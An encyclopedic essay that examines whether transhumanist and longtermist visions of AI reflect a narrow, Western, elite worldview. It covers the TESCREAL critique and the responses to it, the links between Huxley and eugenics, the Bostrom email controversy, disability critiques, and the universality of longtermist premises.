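# Do transhumanist and longtermist visions of AI reflect a narrow, Western, elite worldview?

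## The visions at issue and the argument that they form one ideology

Transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism are overlapping movements concerned with how technology and moral effort should shape the human future. All three have followers among the people who build and fund artificial intelligence (AI). Critics, most prominently the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, say that the three form a single ideology, that it came from a small, wealthy, Western circle, and that it continues the legacy of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity. Longtermist philosophers such as William MacAskill and Toby Ord reply that their values are impartial because they give equal weight to equal interests, no matter who has those interests or when that person lives, and that anyone can share these values.

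Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits of lifespan, body and intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, when he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of Gebru and Torres's work, traces the organised movement to Max More and Tom Morrow's Extropy Institute in 1988. In 1998, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to make the idea academically respectable. Transhumanists look forward to technology producing posthumans, biological or digital beings very different from present humans. Their proposals range from drugs that lengthen healthy life to copying a mind into a computer.

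Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources. It took shape in Oxford around MacAskill and Ord, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was founded there in 2011. Its early concern was global poverty, and its most discussed advice was "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Many members still give to malaria charities and have nothing to do with AI, but 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organisation, came to rank AI safety and governance highest.

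Longtermism, which developed within effective altruism, is the view that making the distant future go better should be one of the main moral aims of people alive today. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Critics often define longtermism in a way that fits only the strong version. AlgorithmWatch, for example, describes longtermism in a position paper as the idea that far-future effects "should dominate decision-making relative to present concerns", a definition many self-described longtermists would reject. Longtermists of both kinds give great weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

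In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the critic Torres (2023) describes the future that transhumanists and longtermists envision as a civilisation of trillions upon trillions of immortal or near-immortal posthumans, spread among the stars and living in radical abundance. Many would exist as software in simulated worlds. In this vision, the most direct route to that future is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and then a superintelligence that would do the remaining engineering for us.

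Calling this picture narrow, Western and elite combines three claims. The first is that the visions grew out of Anglo-American eugenics and still show its influence. The second is that what longtermists present as impartial reflects the preferences of particular people in particular places. The third is that a few rich people hold, fund and spread these views while most of the world worries about other things. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A doctrine with an ugly ancestry may be true, and a doctrine that a dozen people in Oxford hold may be one that everybody would accept on reflection. Archival research can settle a good deal about where the visions came from, but nothing about whether future people count morally.

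### Torres's essays of 2021

Torres spent about a decade inside the movement before turning against it, and made the break public in two 2021 essays, one in Current Affairs and one in Aeon. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces Torres's writing on longtermism with the phrase "disturbing secular religion".

The argument starts from the definition of existential risk. If humanity's potential lies in becoming a technologically mature posthuman civilisation, a disaster that kills billions does not destroy that potential as long as the survivors can rebuild. Bostrom once described such disasters as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres infers that a longtermist always has a reason to neglect poverty or climate change and, worse, that the value of such a future could excuse almost any means of achieving it.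 Torres's remedy in 2021 was "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation".

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan replies that longtermists do not behave this way. Brennan argues that the philosophers who discuss sacrificing lives for a minuscule cut in extinction risk mostly regard the conclusion as a paradox to escape. People who devote their careers to AI risk generally expect dangerous AI within decades, rather than acting on a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is therefore about facts, since someone who believes AI may kill everyone in thirty years doesn't need unusual ethical views to put it ahead of climate change.

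This seems right as a description of how members behave, but it is weaker as a defence of the doctrine. Brennan grants that members speak of "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they refuse to follow an argument once its conclusions become monstrous, and that they struggle to say what principle they use to decide where to stop. Their refusal to act on such conclusions is reassuring about the members, but Torres was asking what their principles permit.

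### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres began working together in late 2022. Their drafts kept filling up with long names of movements, so Torres coined an acronym: TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, (modern) cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their paper "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in 2024, sets out to explain why so many researchers treat AGI as the obvious goal of their field.

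Four of the seven names need explaining. Extropianism was the libertarian transhumanism of More's institute, which advocated boundless expansion and free markets. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to carry technological change beyond human comprehension, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted would happen in 2045. Cosmism here means the programme of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose 2010 manifesto predicts that sentient AIs and uploaded minds will remake the universe. Rationalism here means a community devoted to better reasoning, which has little to do with Descartes and gathered around LessWrong, the website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.

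In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) lists the three kinds of material the paper uses: primary texts by leading figures in the push for AGI, investigative reporting on projects and on money passing between organisations, and secondary literature on the history of eugenics and transhumanism. These methods of intellectual history can show who read whom and who paid whom, but they are a poor way to find out what the average engineer believes.

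Gebru and Torres use this material to argue that four properties unite the bundle. The best documented is a shared set of roots and communities. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement. Ord wrote with Bostrom in defence of human enhancement before effective altruism existed, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute later shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Goertzel got the term "AGI" from Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, and Peter Thiel became an early investor in DeepMind after a Singularity Summit. These communities clearly overlapped, but the further claim that all seven ideologies go back through transhumanism to the eugenics of the early twentieth century needs its own evidence.

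Another property is eschatology, a doctrine about the final destiny of humanity or the world, which in this literature includes both paradise and doom. Pearce writes of "paradise engineering" throughout the universe, while Bostrom calls doom the default outcome of a badly aligned superintelligence. Gebru and Torres also find discriminatory attitudes, above all a preoccupation with IQ that they trace to the first eugenicists. The remaining property is influence, by which they mainly mean the billionaires who endorse and fund some part of the bundle.

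Engineers test a product against a stated job under stated conditions, as they test a bridge for a load. Gebru and Torres argue that AGI has no stated job. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe an algorithm for acting in any environment. Nobody can write a test plan that covers every environment. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped" and write in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that these systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". One of their examples is Galactica, a Meta model that the company advertised for summarising papers, solving mathematics problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days, once users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres want researchers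 to build well-defined systems instead. They reason that because the engineering case for AGI is so poor, something other than engineering must explain its appeal, and they attribute that appeal to the bundle.

The step about testing does not depend on eugenics and would hold whoever had first conceived of AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that a widespread emphasis on AGI threatens researchers' ability to give well-motivated answers about what their field should aim at. The step about testing also supports a weaker conclusion than its wording suggests. A laboratory can test a general system for specific dangers, such as help with a cyberattack, and learn something from the result. It cannot certify the system for every use, but the same is true of a general-purpose computer.

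The claim that this bundle explains the pursuit of general machine intelligence is harder to defend, because scientists had that goal before there were any Extropians. The 1955 workshop proposal that launched the field already aimed at machines performing the most advanced human thought. Gebru and Torres answer that researchers dropped such talk after early promises failed, and that transhumanists revived it in the 2000s under a new name. That makes the bundle a good explanation of the revival, but hardly the only explanation of why firms now spend billions. Torres concedes in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google are also after profit.

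The paper also connects the goal with harm to people far from Silicon Valley. In one case, the chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors were withdrawing because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. The big models of the time performed poorly in those languages. A working local system lost funding because investors believed in a universal machine, whatever they thought about posthumans.

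### One ideology or several

Brennan accepts part of the argument. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it leads to deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI is among the most important technologies for the future, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree on holding elections. Outsiders need a name for this common ground, and they can use "TESCREAL".

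Brennan objects that not everyone who joins a debate believes its premises. An effective altruist can find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing and reject transhumanism outright, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. On Brennan's reading, Torres repeatedly assumes that because these ideas circulate together, anyone who holds one holds the rest.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh criticize the TESCREAL label from the left. They discussed it on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), and in an earlier essay they called it a conspiracy framework in which critics link people and institutions until they seem to form a toxic plot. They say each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that the label hides. Hughes himself, for example, has argued for a democratic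 transhumanism in which the state makes enhancement available to all.

"Conspiracy" is too strong a word for Gebru and Torres's argument. They work largely from published texts and public funding records, and their case requires only that people know one another and read the same things, not that they coordinate in secret. The point about the progressive wing is a stronger objection. If a social democrat can be a transhumanist in good standing, then a libertarian outlook and contempt for the less intelligent are views that some transhumanists hold, not part of transhumanism itself. Defenders of the acronym can fairly reply that social democratic transhumanists did not fund DeepMind.

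Torres has since replied to critics that the seven ideologies are distinct and that neither author ever claimed otherwise. Torres defines a TESCREAList as someone who believes we ought to create posthumans, whether by transforming ourselves or by building AI successors, and would therefore exclude some effective altruists. Torres compares the seven positions to spots on a large wall map that are distinct up close but merge into one when seen from across the room.

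This is a better definition than the one in the 2023 Truthdig essay, which counted anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies" as a TESCREAList. Under that wording, a Rationalist who gave to malaria charities through an EA fund would have qualified. But if membership depends on a particular belief, the size of the movement has to be measured, and Torres offers no survey to support the assertion that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. Torres also admits that the word was meant for people whom its authors consider racist, sexist and dangerous. A term that both describes a belief and accuses its holders will always be hard to use for classification, because people will argue about the accusation instead of checking whether someone holds the belief.

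### Where accelerationists fit

Torres regards accelerationists, who think AI should be developed as fast as possible, and longtermists who fear extinction as rival camps within one ideology. DAIR quotes Torres's verdict on effective accelerationism and effective altruism: "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical." For a while in 2023, the Twitter profile of Andreessen, an accelerationist, read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList", but he later removed the last word.

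As a test case, Torres compares Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who promotes accelerationism online as Beff Jezos. Torres says both look forward to superintelligence and to a civilisation that draws its energy from the stars. Yudkowsky insists that the machines must first share human values, and Verdon does not. Torres calls this a small difference, but it separates shutting the laboratories from racing ahead, and Yudkowsky believes the survival of everyone alive depends on that choice. Grouping the two men together reflects something real about what they imagine, but almost nothing about what either wants a government to do.

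Andreessen fits less well than his profile suggested. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023) presents technology as universalist, making no distinction by race, religion or nationality, and says that technology and free markets together make everybody richer. It also argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths. But the manifesto counts among its enemies a campaign to demoralise society, and it lists "existential risk", the central concept of longtermism, as one of the campaign's names. It also denies being utopian, and mostly promises abundance for human beings. In an earlier essay Andreessen did look forward to augmented intelligence and interstellar travel, so he may still meet Torres's criterion, though barely.

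Elon Musk is harder to place. He called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause in the training of large models, and founded his own AI company three months later. In October 2026 he described humanity as a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do. He had used the image as early as 2014, when he said he hoped it was not true. Musk has not been careful to say whether he means the remark as a forecast or an aim. A forecast would not make him an advocate of human replacement, but an aim would be a clear endorsement of posthuman succession and would support Torres's argument.

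Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, thinks the quarrel between the camps distracts from the simpler question of whose worldview AI systems learn. He cites a Washington Post analysis of a collection of training text from 15 million websites, in which the leading sources included Google's patent database, Wikipedia and English-language newspapers. Training data like this can give a system a narrow worldview even if its builders have no opinion about humanity's long-term future.

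### AI as secularised religion

In Truthdig, Torres compares these visions to religion, arguing that twentieth-century atheists missed the hope and meaning that religion had offered, so they invented a heaven to build for themselves. In this comparison, freezing the dead for later revival stands in for resurrection, and AGI is God, or a demon if it turns against humanity.

Scholars of religion had worked out a more careful version of this argument well before the acronym was coined. Robert Geraci, in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), compared popular books by roboticists and futurists, including Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found the same pattern in both: a sense that the present world is badly wrong, the expectation of a perfect new one, and purified bodies for those who will live in it. In the modern version, the new world is virtual and the purified body is software.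 Beth Singler, an anthropologist, did fieldwork among transhumanists and in groups that await superintelligence. She found both hope and despair about the end of the world, though many of these people would describe themselves as secular.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, takes up Gebru and Torres's account and adds that the threat of apocalypse drives believers to build AGI before anyone else does. This fits the behaviour of founders who warned of extinction and then started AI laboratories, though ordinary rivalry would also explain it.

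However, a resemblance to Christian beliefs about the end of the world does not show that these visions came from Christianity or that they are false. Astronomers also predict the end of the Earth, and they do so without relying on the Book of Revelation. Historians of ideas have long debated whether such a resemblance shows inheritance. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was Christian eschatology with God removed. Hans Blumenberg replied that progress comes from human work within history, whereas the Christian end breaks in from outside, so the resemblance does not prove inheritance. Proving it requires evidence of how the ideas were passed down. Torres's encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* proposes one such path, naming nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism among the movement's roots. Nikolai Fyodorov, who founded that school, was an Orthodox Christian who wanted science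 to raise the dead. But a Russian root fits poorly with the claim that the ideology is Anglo-American, and even a proven line of descent would not settle whether a superintelligent machine is possible or dangerous.

Brennan replies more briefly that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If a community working for a better world counts as a religion, Brennan is "all for religion".

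*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Gebru and Torres's method to their own critique. It argues that nearly everything they say about millenarian technologists echoes theological and ideological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and postmillennialism, the Christian doctrine that a golden age on earth will come before Christ returns. According to the post, those disputes left a deep and mostly unnoticed mark on the political left. The post should have objected that the singularity is not false just because the idea has Christian origins, but the same objection protects Gebru and Torres's warning from the post's own argument. The argument does have force against their charge that their opponents pass off a local outlook as a universal one, since a critique that took its terms from Western theology would have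 no obvious claim to speak from outside the West.

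## Whether these visions descend from eugenics

Gebru and Torres rely heavily on Julian Huxley to argue that these visions of AI descend from eugenics. Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Nobody disputes either fact, but historians disagree about how closely his transhumanism and his eugenics were connected, and some leading transhumanists deny that he has anything to do with their movement.

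### Huxley before and after 1945

Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, finds from Huxley's private papers that he was a fairly ordinary British eugenicist in the 1920s. Huxley favoured segregating and sterilising people whom doctors then labelled feeble-minded. He thought pity was weakening natural selection, and he recommended that Britain copy Sweden's state institute for racial biology. In 1931 he and H. G. Wells wrote that people they considered unteachable could be "bribed or otherwise persuaded to accept voluntary sterilization". Parliament rejected a sterilisation bill that July by 167 votes to 89 (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026, *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*).

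During the 1930s Huxley changed his arguments more than his aim. In *We Europeans* (1935), he and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon attacked Nazi race theory, arguing that "race" had no scientific meaning for human beings. He also came to think that eugenics could not properly begin until everyone had decent food and schooling, because poverty hides genetic differences. In *Scientific Humanisms and the Anthropocene*, Sommer (2020) concludes that Huxley and his allies had by then mostly put off using eugenics to steer evolution. Dunér thinks this is too lenient. She reads Huxley as wanting equal conditions partly because they would expose the hereditary differences on which a scientific programme could then work.

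Huxley's later record supports Dunér. In 1946, shortly before becoming UNESCO's first director-general, he wrote a pamphlet on the organisation's purpose. He accepted that a radical eugenic policy was politically impossible for the time being, but he wanted the public informed so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable" (quoted in *The "good" Eugenicist*, 2021). UNESCO declined to adopt the pamphlet. In the 1960s he still recommended artificial insemination with frozen sperm from outstanding donors, and by then fellow biologists were telling him that human genetics was far too complicated for such a plan.

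After the war, though, Huxley spoke much more about individuals, consent and persuasion. The historian Paul Weindling, who argues that British eugenics continued after 1945, suggests that Huxley kept its image humane by tying it to the new language of human rights. Dunér finds that accusation too moralistic and doesn't fully accept it, but she too thinks a eugenic impulse survived the war in gentler language.

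Sommer's more telling criticism concerns Huxley's universalism. Huxley wanted UNESCO to work towards a single world culture, a synthesis of East and West founded on the science of evolution. Sommer calls this vision elitist and Eurocentric, despite Huxley's efforts to make room for local differences. Africa, for instance, had a special place in his plans as a continent that could develop successfully if it learned from the mistakes of others. Huxley rejected race science and meant to speak for all humanity, but he still assumed that people like himself would be in charge. Critics now say something similar about longtermists, though Huxley's assumption is not evidence that longtermists share it.

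### Haldane and the left

It matters which eugenics the critics mean, because the interwar movement had a left wing. J. B. S. Haldane, a geneticist who later joined the Communist Party, read his essay *Daedalus* to a Cambridge society in 1923. Part of it is written as if by an undergraduate 150 years in the future. The student explains that most English children now develop outside the womb, a process Haldane named ectogenesis, and that a small number of superior men and women supply the eggs and sperm. The student adds that civilisation would have collapsed without this selection, because the "less desirable" had been having more children. Yet in the same essay Haldane ridiculed the eugenic official as a mixture of policeman, priest and procurer.

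Haldane soon criticized actual policy more sharply. In 1924 he complained that members of the Eugenics Education Society opposed helping poor children at the expense of the rich, and he thought it odd to fight the evils of inequality by perpetuating it. He also compared much of what Americans did in the name of eugenics to the Inquisition's use of the gospels. Aylward and colleagues report the historian Diane Paul's judgement that Haldane and others on the left objected to eugenics that served the existing social order, not to eugenics as such.

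This history helps transhumanists by showing that ideas descended from eugenics need not be right-wing or racist. But it also shows that egalitarian politics did not stop people from holding eugenic ideas. Haldane attacked class prejudice while imagining a future in which a chosen few become everybody's parents.

### Where the word came from

The word "transhumanism" is weak evidence of descent from eugenics, since several people arrived at it separately. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot 'transhumanisme'*, date Huxley's coinage to a 1951 lecture, rather than to 1927 as many accounts do. The mistake probably comes from a 1957 revision of a book he first published in 1927. Dunér found a private note, dated 11 February 1951, in which Huxley took the idea from a phrase in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* and proposed "Transhumanism for the religion of the future". Huxley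 used the word in public in Washington that April.

Others used "transhumanism" or related words before Julian Huxley did. Dante invented an Italian verb, *trasumanar*, for passing beyond the human on the way to God. The French engineer Jean Coutrot put a "précis of transhumanism" on the programme of a conference in May 1939, and the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall discussed St Paul's transhumanism in 1940. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, later a friend of Huxley's, was also using related forms by then. Coutrot knew Huxley's brother Aldous, so the word may have reached Julian that way, but Dard and Moatti doubt that this can now be settled. Even a French origin would link the word to eugenics, since Coutrot signed off a letter to Alexis Carrel, a Nobel-winning surgeon and eugenicist, with his "transhumanist" sentiments.

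Huxley's best-known statement is the 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, which compares humanity to someone "suddenly appointed managing director" of evolution. In the Los Angeles Review of Books essay *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, the historian Jessica Riskin comments that another word for taking up that post was eugenics. Read alone, Huxley's essay is milder, since it is mostly about education, ugly towns and the inner life, and never mentions eugenics. But in a passage on population growth, he says that "quality of people, not mere quantity" must be the aim. That phrase might be innocent from almost any other educational reformer, but it is hard to read that way from Huxley, who took over the Eugenics Society two years later.

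### Russian Cosmism

Some of what transhumanists hope for also arose well outside the Anglo-American tradition. Fyodorov, the Moscow librarian who founded Russian Cosmism, wanted humanity to resurrect all its ancestors and settle them across the universe. This is nearly the reverse of eugenics, because Fyodorov did not want to select anyone and thought that progress benefiting only the latest generation betrayed the earlier ones.

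His successors were less consistent. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the rocket pioneer who read in Fyodorov's library as a young man, combined his plans for space travel with proposals for selective breeding. Cosmism's influence on Californian transhumanism is also poorly documented. No book-length English translation of Fyodorov appeared until 1990, after Max More had launched his movement, and Ben Goertzel adopted the name "cosmism" for his own programme only later. Cosmism therefore looks more like a parallel case than a source, but it shows that people could want to abolish death and colonise space without learning it from British eugenicists.

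### What More's movement took from Huxley

More maintains that he coined "transhumanism" in its modern sense in 1990 and that Huxley's use came to light years later. Natasha Vita-More, another of the movement's founding figures, calls the connection a misconception and says Huxley only wanted people to create a better environment for themselves.

Dunér found evidence that complicates this account in early issues of More's magazine *Extropy*. A 1991 list of new words credited "transhuman" to Julian Huxley and "transhumanism" to More himself. A revised list two years later defined the transhuman as someone on the way to becoming "biologically, neurologically, and genetically posthuman", and no longer mentioned Huxley. Huxley's term could also have reached More indirectly. In 1965 the science writer D. S. Halacy recommended Huxley's "transhuman" in a book on cyborgs. The futurist FM-2030 (born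 Fereidoun Esfandiary) used Halacy's book, and in 1989 More gave FM-2030's own book on transhumans a favourable review.

Huxley's and More's ideas also overlap. Both men regarded the human species as unfinished and wanted it to take charge of its own evolution. But Huxley focused on the species and for much of his life wanted experts to do the planning, while More focused on the individual and rejected central control. More also treated personal death as the greatest evil, a subject that interested Huxley much less. Dunér herself allows that More may have invented transhumanism independently, and that technology and culture would probably have developed the same way even if Huxley had never coined the word.

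The Extropians thus did not inherit a breeding programme from eugenics. Huxley influenced them only slightly, and much of that influence came second-hand. But the connection is more than a shared word, because the Extropians had recognisably the same ambition to direct human evolution, though they left the choices to individual customers rather than the state.

### The Bostrom case

Critics usually cite Nick Bostrom as evidence of a present-day connection. In 1996, as a student in London, he posted to the Extropians' mailing list during a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. He asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and said that he liked the sentence and believed it. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear such a remark.

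Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, after learning that somebody was searching the archive. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it disgusting, said he had apologised for it within a day, and wrote that it did not accurately represent his views "then or now". He attributed unequal outcomes, including some disparities in cognitive capacity, to unequal access to education, nutrients and health care. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and left that debate to others. He denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening and some enhancement.

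Torres, who had found the email in the archive, took the apology as confirmation that eugenic thinking runs through longtermism. Many other critics complained that Bostrom had withdrawn the slur but not the claim. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words and restated its belief that all people count equally.

The complaint has some force, because Bostrom wrote in 1996 that he believed the claim and did not say plainly in 2023 that he had been wrong. But his critics often wrongly equated declining to judge a scientific question with holding the racist answer to it.

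Oxford University, Bostrom's employer, closed an investigation of him in August 2023. According to an extract he appended to his apology, the university told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and accepted the apology as sincere. The finding concerns Bostrom's conduct and character, not whether his philosophy has eugenic elements.

Bostrom's published work is better evidence on that question. In "Existential Risks", the 2002 paper that gave the field its central concept, he listed "dysgenic pressures" among the dangers. He suggested that advanced civilisation might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and noted that in some places such people seemed to be having fewer children. Haldane's imaginary undergraduate had the same worry. It is striking that Bostrom included it in a list of threats to humanity's future, but he put "dysgenic" in quotation marks, pointed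 out that IQ scores had been rising for a century, and concluded that evolution works too slowly for the problem to matter before other technology overtakes it.

One man's record can't establish what a movement believes. Bostrom's email is evidence about him as a student and what he felt free to post on that list, but it doesn't show how many subscribers agreed. The 2002 paper is stronger evidence because he prepared it for publication and later researchers built on it. But they mostly took up its definition of existential risk and its discussion of engineered pandemics and AI, and did little with its entry on fertility.

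### Choice as a defence

Transhumanists usually answer the charge of eugenics by saying that states committed the crimes of eugenics, whereas transhumanists want individuals to decide. Bostrom has called the goal of a better world through a centrally imposed vision "passé". Max More adds a principle he named morphological freedom, the freedom to alter one's own body at will. Hughes's democratic transhumanism adds publicly funded access to enhancement. Philosophers often call genetic selection "liberal eugenics" when individuals or parents choose it and no state imposes it.

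Choice separates transhumanists from the Nazis and from the American states that sterilised people by force, but much less clearly from Huxley. As early as the 1920s he dismissed the association of eugenics with "eugenic policemen" as a travesty, and after the war he relied on education and consent. Dunér also compares what the eugenicist Herbert Brewer and Bostrom wrote about parents. In 1935 Brewer expected parents to feel a deeper bond with a child whose traits they had chosen through artificial insemination. In 2003 Bostrom speculated that some parents might find an enhanced child easier to love.

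A better distinction is the purpose of the choices. Huxley wanted parents to choose freely so that the species would improve. On the liberal view, no one has a duty to improve the species, and a couple who decline every test have done nothing wrong. This is a real moral difference, but if many parents selected embryos for intelligence, a population could still change in the direction the old eugenicists wanted without anyone having ordered it. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that selecting the most promising of ten embryos might add eleven or twelve IQ points, provided that geneticists became far better at predicting the trait.

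### Wolbring and the rising bar

Gregor Wolbring, a biochemist and disability scholar in Calgary who was born without legs because of the drug thalidomide, thinks the defence based on choice misses the main problem. He studies ableism, which means favouring certain abilities and treating people who lack them as lesser. Societies already treat a typical body as the standard and people like him as falling short of it. He argues that transhumanists extend this judgement to everyone, because they see every unenhanced body as defective. (Huxley had called the great majority of human beings "sub-standard".) As enhancements spread, employers and schools come to expect them, and the level of ability that counts as normal rises. People who can't afford the enhancements or don't want them then become what Wolbring calls the "techno-poor disabled", even though their bodies haven't changed.

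This argument doesn't require coercion. If most surgeons took a safe drug that steadied their hands, a hospital could reasonably prefer them. A surgeon who refused might have to look for other work, but no one would force them to take the drug.

One reply draws on the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. Under this test, anyone who opposes raising some human ability should say whether lowering it would be good. If they think it would not, they should explain why the present level is best, and without an explanation they are probably just attached to the status quo. Mass literacy made life harder for people who could not read, but hardly anyone concludes that it was a mistake. Wolbring can accept all of this, because the test is only about how much of an ability is desirable. He is asking what happens to people who have less of it, who may be treated with contempt even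 in a country that teaches nearly everyone to read.

Hughes's public provision would help people who want an enhancement but can't pay for it. For those who don't want one, the transhumanist Anders Sandberg argues that morphological freedom also protects the right to stay as one is, and he counts pressure on disabled people to become "normal" as a violation of it. This is the best of the replies, but libertarian transhumanists may not like what it implies, because a right to refuse offers little protection unless somebody stops employers from penalising people who use it.

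Disabled people themselves disagree. Peter Scott-Morgan, a British roboticist, learned in 2017 that he had motor neurone disease and set out to become a "full cyborg". He had surgeons remove his larynx to protect his lungs, and he spoke through a synthetic copy of his voice and an animated copy of his face until he died in 2022. He saw this as a way to thrive and hoped that others would follow. The journalist John Hockenberry, who uses a wheelchair, argued in 2001 that disabled people were ahead of everybody else in joining bodies to machines. Neither man treated his body as shameful, which counts against the idea that transhumanism must express contempt for disability. But their example has no bearing on Wolbring's prediction about what happens once the healthy majority joins in.

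### Ancestry and justification

Even if transhumanism and longtermism were proven to descend from eugenics, that would not make them false. Statistics is a parallel case. R. A. Fisher, a lifelong eugenicist, wrote some of his most important early papers in the offices of the Eugenics Education Society, as Aylward and colleagues describe. His work on the design of experiments underlies the randomised trials that doctors now rely on. His eugenics is not a reason to doubt a vaccine trial, because anyone can check that randomisation works.

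Ancestry is still a reason to look carefully for inherited mistakes, in this case the ranking of people by intelligence. Valuing intelligence, or wanting more of it for oneself, is harmless enough, but it would be a mistake to hold that cleverer people matter more or that the births of less clever people are a threat. Bostrom's entry on dysgenic pressures comes close to the second view. He makes a claim about what keeps a civilisation going, which someone could accept while giving everyone's interests equal weight. But anyone who goes on to treat other people's children as a danger to humanity's future has adopted the central belief of the old eugenics, even if they would leave all reproductive choices to parents.

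## Whether longtermist values are universal

Longtermists claim that their view is impartial, which would mean that no one's children count for less than anyone else's. If that is true, it matters less that a small circle in Oxford developed the view, because people anywhere could accept its values.

### The argument premise by premise

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) rests on three premises: future people count, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives go better. Ord had made much the same case in *The Precipice* (2020), with more attention to extinction.

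In support of the first premise, MacAskill imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail. If a child will later cut herself on the shards, he argues, it makes no difference whether that happens next week or in a century. Ord argues that people don't matter less because they live later, just as they don't matter less because they live far away. MacAskill claims only that future people matter significantly, not that they count equally, and he allows that we may owe something extra to our families and to contemporaries who have benefited us.

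The second premise, that future people could far outnumber those alive today, is a matter of arithmetic. If humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and the population stays at its present size, eighty trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for every person now alive.

To support the third premise, MacAskill points to carbon dioxide, which will affect the climate for hundreds of thousands of years. Extinction would be the most lasting effect, and Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. MacAskill also worries about "lock-in", in which one set of values governs the world more or less permanently, perhaps because AI enforces it.

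MacAskill calls these premises simple and not particularly controversial. Plant (2023) disagrees in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, but most people of the far future are hypothetical, because whether they ever live depends on our choices. Many philosophers think that we ought to make people happy, but that creating new happy people is morally neutral. MacAskill rejects this and favours something close to the total view, on which the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, so adding a happy person improves the world. Plant objects that MacAskill presents the argument to general readers as common sense when it may depend on a view that many philosophers won't accept.

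Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to leave a broken bottle where a future child could step on the glass. But the child in this example is going to exist anyway, and far fewer people agree that it would be a loss if she were never born. The longtermist claim that extinction is much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone depends on this second judgment, which the example doesn't support.

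### Precedents outside the West

MacAskill offers evidence that concern for later generations is not limited to one culture. Under the oral constitution of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois Confederacy, leaders are to think of "the coming generations" as well as the present one. The Onondaga faithkeeper Oren Lyons describes weighing each decision by its effect on the seventh generation to come.

This is good evidence for the first premise, but the Haudenosaunee principle differs from longtermism in how far ahead it looks and why. Resilience's *Seventh Generation vs. (sigh) 'Longtermism'* (2023) describes seven generations as the limit of physical contact, since someone in the middle of the chain could hold a great-great-grandparent's hand as a child and a great-great-grandchild's in old age. A person can feel bound to those descendants without thinking that a larger population is better, or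 that a million years of possible people should outweigh the living.

The best precedent for impartiality is Chinese. Mozi, who was probably an artisan, taught in the fifth century BCE that people should practice *jian'ai*, or impartial concern. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi (Mo-tzu, c. 400s—300s B.C.E.)* defines this as concern for others' welfare that makes no distinction between self and other, or between associates and strangers. His followers acted on it by helping small states withstand sieges. *Mozi*, a profile on a website about utilitarianism, calls Mohism China's first universalist, impartial ethic.

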